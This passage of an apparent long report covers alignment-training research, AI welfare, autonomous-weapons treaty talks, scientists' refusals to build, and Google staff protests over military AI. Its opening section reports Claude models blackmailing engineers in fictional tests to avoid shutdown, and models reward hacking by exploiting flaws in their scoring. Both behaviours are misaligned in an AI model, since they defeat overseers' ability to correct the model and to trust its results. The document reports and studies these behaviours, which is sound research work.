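| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The benefit also persisted after further training. When both models then had instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned act 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. These were small models answering two-option questions, so the result may not carry over to a powerful agent on a long task.

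Anthropic has used a similar method on much larger models. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not prepared the models to act through software tools. The models fell back on patterns from text in their earlier training, probably including science fiction. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers blamed internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", rather than rude users.

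Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment, the training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on only three million tokens of these conversations cut misaligned behaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the quality of the answers. The users in these conversations were often considering breaking a rule, so they were not examples of good conduct.

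Later experiments suggest that such training can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further for its task) on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

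*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure involving reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring to get credit without doing the task properly. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave in other ways. To stop the misbehaviour from spreading, the researchers trained a model on documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers reflected that claim, even under hostile questioning, but the misbehaviour still spread. Instructions given during the reward hacking training itself, describing the hacking as acceptable, worked much better.

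Gawdat is therefore partly right, since text that people write can influence how a model behaves. But the text in these experiments described how an AI acts, which is different from a user saying thank you. The 164 examples that reversed the ship dispatcher's choices also mattered because researchers put them into the final stage of training, which no user can do. This is a bigger obstacle than quantity. Someone who types 1,000 tokens a day could match the length of those examples in less than three months, although writing the five billion tokens that Tice's group added would take nearly 14,000 years.

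Members of the public can still contribute if a developer selects their work. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI in some of their experiments, and they thank a team called Hyperstition for curating them. Writing such a story seems a more promising way to influence a model than being polite to it.

### What companies and lawmakers can change

Companies can change a model's behaviour for all its users at once. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. This is a company commitment, so OpenAI could withdraw it.

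The law has so far given people more information and some power to object. A California statute, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose what they train on. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described OpenAI's first filing as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. These disclosures do not let a reader check which stories or chats a company selected, and the statute does not require the company to select better ones. European data protection law also lets users object to a company processing their data. Meta promised in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) to honour every objection form it receives. Each objection removes only one person's data, so the company can still train on everyone else's.

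If chatbots have interests, companies can also protect them more reliably than polite users can. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, as a precaution "in case such welfare is possible". Before releasing one of these models, Claude Opus 4, the company had examined its preferences and reported apparent distress and a consistent aversion to harmful requests, such as those for sexual content involving minors. This is weak evidence of feeling, because companies train their models to refuse such requests, and we would expect aversion whether or not the models feel anything. But the feature costs little, and it covers abusive users, who are the least likely to respond to an appeal for kindness.

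Proposals for binding rules on AI welfare take opposing approaches. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because he feared it would create suffering. In 2025, an Ohio legislator introduced a bill to declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personhood. Neither proposal would require users to be polite to chatbots, but Metzinger's would restrict developers, who decide whether such systems exist.

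### What kindness can do for safety

Saying please to a chatbot probably does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control over AI. It may slightly change the next answer, and memory may extend the effect to the user's later chats. Beyond that, it matters only if a company selects the conversation and trains on the user's side of it. Honest ratings are more likely to help, although the company still decides how much weight to give them.

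The fear that a future AI will remember rude people gives little safety reason to be kind to chatbots. A later model could learn from old chats without learning who wrote them. Anthropic removes the link to a user's ID before using chats, and Google's service providers review them without account details. An AI system with access to a company's account records might be able to identify people, at least until the company deletes those records. But a system that would punish someone for an old insult has dangerous motives, and the way to fix that is to train it differently. A system that seized power for some other reason would have no obvious reason to spare polite people.

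Politeness to chatbots could do a little harm if people mistook it for a safety measure, because it might reduce support for stronger ones, as the green electricity nudge did for the carbon tax. No experiment described here tested this with chatbots, so the possibility is only a reason not to overstate the benefits of kindness.

It is an open question whether chatbots can be harmed, and whether contempt for them makes people harsher with one another. Someone who takes either possibility seriously has a reason to be kind to chatbots, even if kindness never makes AI safer.

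## Scientists who refuse to build

Scientists who refuse to build a technology can be expected to have more influence over it than people who refuse to use it. An AI company loses little when one subscriber leaves, but it depends on a limited number of skilled staff. Such refusals have had mixed results. Biologists paused two kinds of experiment in 1974, and binding rules followed two years later. Since 2018, thousands of AI researchers have pledged not to work on autonomous weapons, but armies have continued to develop them.

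### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is the best-known refusal by AI researchers. Its signers hold that no machine should ever decide to kill a person, and they promise to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who do. They object morally to killings for which perhaps nobody is to blame, and they fear an arms race that governments have no means of managing.

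The pledge asks governments for international norms, regulations and laws against these weapons. Because such laws do not exist, the signers write, they will hold themselves to a high standard. They offered the personal promise as a stopgap until governments put these structural levers in place.

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched the pledge in July 2018 with signatures from more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90. Signatories included Google DeepMind and its head Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). The institute's page now shows 5,218 signatures. Some signatories had earlier signed letters asking the United Nations to act, but DSIAC's *Elon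 Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) notes that this was the first time they had promised anything about their own work.

The signers promised less than the headlines suggested. The institute defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, targets and kills a person without anyone making the final decision. This excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signer could therefore still work on most of the military AI that existed in 2018. Many signers were academics who had no plans to build weapons, so the promise didn't require them to change their work.

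No one could enforce the pledge. Google DeepMind's parent company made its own promise not to build AI for weapons after staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but dropped it years later, in February 2025.

### Twelve years of treaty talks

Governments were already discussing these weapons when the pledge appeared, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and booby traps. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts that has met every year since. At the time of the pledge, 26 countries supported some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development.

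The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (UN, 2025), so the result could be law or advice.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Agreeing on the definition had taken them twelve years.

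The Washington Post found that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards before agreement was reached, including a requirement that people review the targets AI selects, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds details from the newspaper's account, which is based on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. Over about 15 hours, the two delegations also removed a passage on ethics and the requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably. Each brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller countries could not keep up with the changes.

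The convention's review conference, which meets every five years or so, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which favours a treaty, but his account of the wording is specific. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

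The members therefore adopted a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment seems better founded, because the members have already spent three years on elements of an instrument without saying what kind, and any of them can still veto a treaty in 2028. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the talks' chairman said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026).

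Governments disagree about whether the laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia argues that they do, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. The laws of war require every attacker, whatever the weapon, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Most governments reply that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. These governments have the better argument on accountability, since it is hard to say who committed a war crime if no person chose the target.

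Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. By the group's count, 98 had told the conference that they supported negotiations or were open to them. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, which have some of the most advanced weapons programmes.

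Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as campaigners and willing governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the countries that joined, and the main military powers would stay outside and could keep building the weapons. Members can also leave, as several European countries recently did with the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Still, the treaty could make the weapons harder to sell and more shameful to use, which was part of the pledge's aim.

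### What armies have fielded meanwhile

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, explains that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that recognise targets and steer themselves towards them. She does not think fully autonomous drones dominate the battlefield yet, but considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

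A few autonomous weapons may already have killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* presents this as the first autonomous killing of humans, while Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes it as unconfirmed. Caution is sensible because Kokhanovskyy had a product to promote.

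Ukraine makes a similar accusation against Russia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the drone's remains believe they can prove that AI chose the final target, according to a New York Times report summarised in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The accusation needs outside confirmation because Ukraine is at war with Russia, but the physical evidence gives it some weight.

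AI also chooses targets for weapons that people still fire. According to InternetUA's summary, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The 2018 pledge does not cover this if a person approves each strike. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which calls for human judgement over autonomous weapons, may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by late September.

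### The physicists who turned down missile defence money

Scientists had organised a larger refusal three decades earlier. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. They thought a reliable shield was technically impossible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

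By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. That share matters more than the total because the opinion of those departments counted most. By contrast, the 5,218 people who signed the weapons pledge are spread across the world and every branch of AI, and most of the field has not signed.

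Even so, the Pentagon had no difficulty spending the money. Its research office received many more proposals than it could fund, and most of the budget went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, where few people had signed. The boycott did more damage to the programme's reputation. The office's head had said openly that enlisting university scientists would help to sell the programme to Congress, and the signatures made that much harder.

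Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan requested, approving about $3.2 billion of his $4.8 billion request for 1987. The boycott probably contributed, but so did the federal deficit and expert criticism unrelated to any pledge. The computer scientist David Parnas, for example, resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in June 1985 and published essays arguing that the software could never be trusted because nobody could test it under real conditions. Spending still ran to billions of dollars a year until the Soviet Union collapsed. The scientists at most slowed the programme, and they won no rule against it.

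### How a pause in biology became a rule

The 1974 pause concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

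In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

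That meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, had about 150 participants, who replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants, so a scientist who ignored them now risked the whole laboratory's funding. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that applied the rules to everyone there, including companies.

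The pause held in open research at most, although Berg wrote in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008) that scientists everywhere had observed it. The Soviet Union set up a secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s that later used genetic engineering, and the Asilomar organisers had kept weapons off the agenda. The rules worked on scientists who published their results and depended on public grants, but not on a military that did neither.

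Three conditions made the pause easy to turn into a rule. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique in 1974, so most of the people who mattered knew one another. The NIH paid for much of the work and had no stake in the particular experiments at issue. The letter described those experiments so exactly that any biologist could tell whether a plan fell under it. It also helped that the pause was short and came before the biotechnology industry, whose first big company, Genentech, was founded in 1976.

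Biologists are now trying to repeat this with mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and human and animal immune systems might fail to notice it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists concluded that such an organism could cause lethal infections across many species. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for attempts unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so scientists had little to lose by stopping. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

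### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The table compares the five technologies on the conditions that helped in 1974.

| Technology | Few laboratories able to do it? | One main funder willing to set limits? | Clear line between allowed and forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Largely, in the United States | Yes, two kinds of experiment |
| Missile defence, 1985 | No, many contractors | No, the funder wanted the work done | Yes, money from one programme |
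| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | No, and small firms can build them | No, many armies pay | No agreed definition until 2026 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | No, but there are few funders | Yes, a mirror organism that can reproduce |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes | No, many investors, and they expect profits | Partly |

Frontier AI meets the condition about numbers, which is the best reason to think a pause is possible. But each frontier developer is a business with rivals, and its investors would lose money during a pause. The scientists at Asilomar risked only a delay and perhaps losing credit for a discovery.

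No funder can do what the NIH did. Technology companies, investors and customers fund AI, and the US government is also a keen buyer. The nearest equivalent may be control over the supply of advanced chips, because a handful of companies make them and every laboratory needs them. But a chip maker that sells to AI companies profits from their growth, so it resembles the missile defence office more than the NIH. Governments could restrict the supply by law, but that would be a structural lever.

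A clear line is also hard to draw. A compute threshold is exact, but it only roughly tracks danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. A line based on dangerous abilities would fit the risk better, but a developer may learn that a model has them only after training it, whereas Berg's colleagues could recognise a forbidden experiment before they began. AI meets one of the three conditions fully and another in part, so a voluntary pause by scientists is less likely to become a rule than it was in 1974.

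### What one refusal takes away

A scientist who turns down a job can also ask what difference the refusal makes if nobody else joins in. Let *v* be the amount the refuser would have contributed to the project, and *r* the fraction of it that a substitute supplies. The direct effect of refusing is then (1 − *r*) × *v*. Any influence on other people's behaviour, the signal, comes on top of that. If its value is *s*, the total effect is:

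(1 − *r*) × *v* + *s*

Suppose a worker's contribution, *v*, is 100 units of work. If *r*, the share a replacement would supply, is 0.9 because many good candidates want the job, the project loses 10 units when the worker refuses, and ten such refusals equal the complete loss of one worker. If *r* is 0.5 because the refuser has a rare skill, the project loses 50 units, and two refusals have the same effect. If each refusal also sends a public signal worth 30 units, the totals rise to 40 and 80. The signal then accounts for three-quarters of the replaceable worker's effect but less than half of the rare worker's, so people who are easy to replace have the most reason to refuse in public.

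The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in late 1944, once he knew that Germany was not close to building one. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his refusal did not serve as a signal. The project finished on time without him. He had his influence later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

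For the 2018 pledge, *v* must be discounted further because most signers would never have worked on autonomous weapons. If one signer in 50 would otherwise have done so, and *r* was 0.9, each signature removed an average of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of a worker's output. All 5,218 signatures would then have deprived the world's weapons projects of the output of about ten people. Both inputs are guesses, but the result would have to be far larger to matter to an army. The pledge could matter only as a signal, and it did not persuade the governments that were blocking a treaty.

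The value of *r* also depends on how many people refuse. A company that needs ten engineers and has 100 equally good applicants loses nothing until more than 90 of them refuse. If only 12 people in the world can do the job, the third refusal leaves a post empty. Refusals therefore work best in small fields, or when enough people refuse together, as in a strike.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in 1973 in which *r* is greater than 1. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he declines, it will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. With an *r* of 1.2, his refusal would add 20 units to the project. Williams objected that this calculation treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh and ignores that he would be the one doing the work. Many of the scientists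 who refuse have a similar reason. They don't want to take part, whether or not their absence changes anything, so an argument about replacement does not address their objection.

It does answer anyone whose only reason for refusing is to reduce the risk. It also undermines a common excuse. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the thought that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". That may be true, but for a pioneer with rare ideas, *r* may have been well below 1, at least for several years.

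### Whether to work at a frontier developer

People who worry about AI disagree most sharply about whether to work for the companies that build it. George's dilemma is part of the case for joining. If careful people stay away, less careful ones will take the jobs and make the decisions. Some safety research also needs access to the newest models, as Anthropic's experiments on its own Claude models did. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He joined Anthropic anyway, to work on Claude's character. Evan Hubinger has evidently reached a similar conclusion, since he put the risk of extinction above ten per cent while staying at Anthropic.

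Opponents reply that safety staff help speed up the race. A model that behaves well is easier to sell, and respected researchers make a company look responsible. The researchers' judgement may also suffer, because they come to own valuable shares and have friends at the company. For these reasons, Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, has argued that people who fear AI should oppose the companies from outside.

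If an engineer who makes models more capable is excused because someone else would do the work anyway, then a safety researcher does less good by joining an AI company, for the same reason. The net effect of joining depends on which kind of work is harder to replace. Suppose a researcher would add 10 units to safety and, by improving the product, 15 units to the race, and that a unit of one cancels a unit of the other. If a substitute would supply half of the safety work and 90% of the rest, joining adds 5 units to safety and 1.5 to the race, a net gain of 3.5. If a substitute would supply 90% of both, joining adds 1 unit to safety and 1.5 to the race, a net loss of 0.5.

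So the case for joining depends on a shortage of people who can do the safety work. The shortage was severe when only a few dozen people worked on the subject, and it has eased as companies pay more for that work. The best researchers are probably still scarce, as are people willing to tell a chief executive to delay a product. For an ordinary engineer who would work on making models more capable, the formula gives almost no effect either way. The remaining considerations are the signal and the engineer's conscience, and both are reasons to refuse.

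Career advisers who take the risk seriously fall between the two camps. The best known is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do the most good. In 2022 it asked 22 people who knew the field whether someone worried about AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities, and their answers varied widely. 80,000 Hours itself advises that working at a leading AI company can do a great deal of good or harm, depending on the role and the company. It is much more positive about jobs in safety, security and policy than about those that mainly speed up development.

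Critics thought this was too generous. In 2024 the blogger Raymond Arnold argued on the forum LessWrong that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising any jobs at OpenAI, because the company had treated its safety staff badly. 80,000 Hours kept listing safety and security jobs there and left out most others. This is a reasonable compromise if a job's title is a reliable guide to the work, but companies can move people between teams and decide how much computing power each team gets.

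Jan Leike's experience shows how badly doing safety research inside a frontier developer can go. He helped to lead the OpenAI team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. He resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place for the research. Within two weeks he had moved to Anthropic, so he still believed in doing the work inside a frontier developer.

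Jacob Coxon, by contrast, had worked at both companies before he accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. People who leave have inside knowledge but may also have grievances, while those who stay have a financial interest in thinking well of their employer. Testimony deserves somewhat more weight when people give up valuable shares to speak.

A third option is to join under conditions. Before signing the contract, someone might decide to leave if the company abandons its published safety policy, denies the safety team the resources it promised, or forbids staff to criticise it after they go. Such conditions work only if outsiders, or at least colleagues, could tell that the company had broken them. A vague condition such as "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is easy to reinterpret after three years on a good salary. It also helps to write the conditions down,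 show them to a friend outside the industry and save enough money to leave.

If researchers keep these conditions private, they are only making a pledge to themselves, and the company has no reason to respond to it. A chief executive who knows that 50 senior researchers will leave if the safety budget falls has a reason to protect it, because losing 50 at once would lower *r* in a way that one resignation cannot. For that to work, the employees would need to know one another's conditions, and the company would need to let them talk about it.

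## Google employees and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Employees who refuse together can put pressure on a company in ways that a single resignation cannot. Thousands of Google employees did this in 2018 when they objected to a Pentagon contract, and the company agreed to let it lapse. Google also promised in writing not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and in 2026 it gave the Pentagon access to its Gemini models for classified work, although hundreds of employees had asked it not to.

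### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would search the footage and mark objects such as vehicles and people for an analyst to check. Google supplied machine-learning tools and helped adapt them. It said the technology only flagged images for human review and was not for offensive use. Many employees thought that finding people in drone footage was too close to choosing whom to strike. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes Maven's analysis as part of the military's targeting work.

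Reporters revealed Google's role in March 2018. In April, employees published a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". It asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Some 3,000 people had signed by April (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*), and the total passed 4,000 (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes). Press accounts at the time reported that about a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

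Google published its AI Principles a few days later. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons and other technologies designed mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology and got a narrower one on weapons. Whether the narrower ban would have excluded Maven is debatable, since Maven's software found objects and other people decided whether to strike.

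In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The principles were therefore probably one reason for the withdrawal, but not the only one.

The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company that had never shared the Google employees' objections, took over much of the work, alongside other contractors. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. Other companies had therefore almost entirely replaced Google. The protest kept Google out of this kind of work for several years, but the military still used AI to find targets.

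### Belfield's explanation

Soon after the victory, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed it to a shared culture and a shortage of skilled people.

AI researchers attended the same few conferences, published their papers and code openly, and had strong norms of responsibility. This made it easier for them to agree on what to oppose. They were also willing to leave their jobs. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

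Google employees' objections carried more weight because AI specialists were scarce. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

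Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He borrows five conditions from labour economics and finds that four favoured AI workers:

- **Products.** Google's services need constant maintenance, and it sells to the public, so a dispute in the newspapers can hurt it more than it would hurt a company with a few large clients.
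- **Production.** The work depended on highly skilled people, and a skeleton crew could not have kept it going.
- **The job market.** Companies wanted more AI specialists than they could find.
- **Commitment.** Employees were willing to act together.

The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public, even after they left.

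Belfield also warned that universities were training more specialists, which would weaken current employees' position unless demand grew as fast. A larger workforce might have less of a common culture, and companies might move from research to routine implementation, which needs fewer rare skills. When a secret project to build a censored search engine for China came to light in August 2018, two Google employees raised a different concern, writing that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

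His account fits Maven well, but it rests on a handful of cases, mostly from 2018, so it cannot show whether culture or scarcity mattered more. He also gives little weight to how easily Google could withdraw. According to press accounts, the contract was initially worth $9 million to $15 million, although managers hoped it would lead to far larger ones. Google could also let the contract expire rather than break it.

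### Project Nimbus

Google's next disputed contract was harder to leave. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal. Israeli officials said the terms barred the companies from stopping the service because of a boycott or refusing it to particular government bodies.

Hundreds of workers at the two companies signed letters and joined demonstrations, arguing that the technology would help Israel's military occupation of Palestinian territory. The companies have maintained that the contract is not for military workloads, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

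In April 2024 employees held sit-ins over the Nimbus contract at Google's offices in New York and California. Google called the police and dismissed 28 people that week. The group behind the protest later put the number dismissed at about 50. In 2018 the employees who left over Maven had resigned, and Google had negotiated with those who stayed. The Nimbus dismissals showed that employees could now be fired for protesting, although Google's stated reason was disruption of the workplace. The contract remains in force.

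### How Google dropped its promise on weapons

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement. Google now has a general test of whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, instead of a list of things it would not build.

Hassabis has since said that the principles "haven't changed". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in 2026, disputes this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. His objection is sound, because even if a company applies the new test carefully, nobody outside can say in advance what it forbids.

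Google's 2018 promise was only a company commitment, so the employees who won it had no way to enforce it. A clause in a contract with an outside body, or a rule that the board could change only after consulting staff, would have given them at least some warning or a right to object.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the dispute became public in February. As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Hundreds signed, most of them from Google.

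The letter addressed the collective action problem. It argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in first, and that this strategy would fail if employees at each company knew where the others stood. But employees cannot make commitments on behalf of their employers. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and Google was then the largest company still holding out.

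Turner was trying to stop Google from following. He judged that Pichai would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because AI projects depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of the Gemini project, who had also signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

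Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. An internal review body would advise on military contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Google's cloud division, which sells to the Pentagon, would hold two of the body's seven seats. Management could overrule the body, but AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and Turner says they never told him whether they had evaluated it. This account gives only Turner's side. He resigned over the outcome and declines to describe his private lunch with Dean.

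The Maven protest still affected these negotiations eight years later. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under staff pressure. The signatures on the legal brief added to their concern. The protest's success may therefore have delayed the new deal, and may also have given the Pentagon a reason to want terms that left Google little control.

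### What Google signed

By late April 2026, more than 580 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), published on 27 April. Google signed an agreement for classified work at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, which lets a customer's own software use them.

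The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts whom Nolan consulted said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google also cannot veto a lawful use and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

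Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that the rest might undermine the guarantee. On the evidence available, Google's employees got weaker terms than OpenAI's, even though Google had two more months to negotiate and could see what critics had said about OpenAI's contract.

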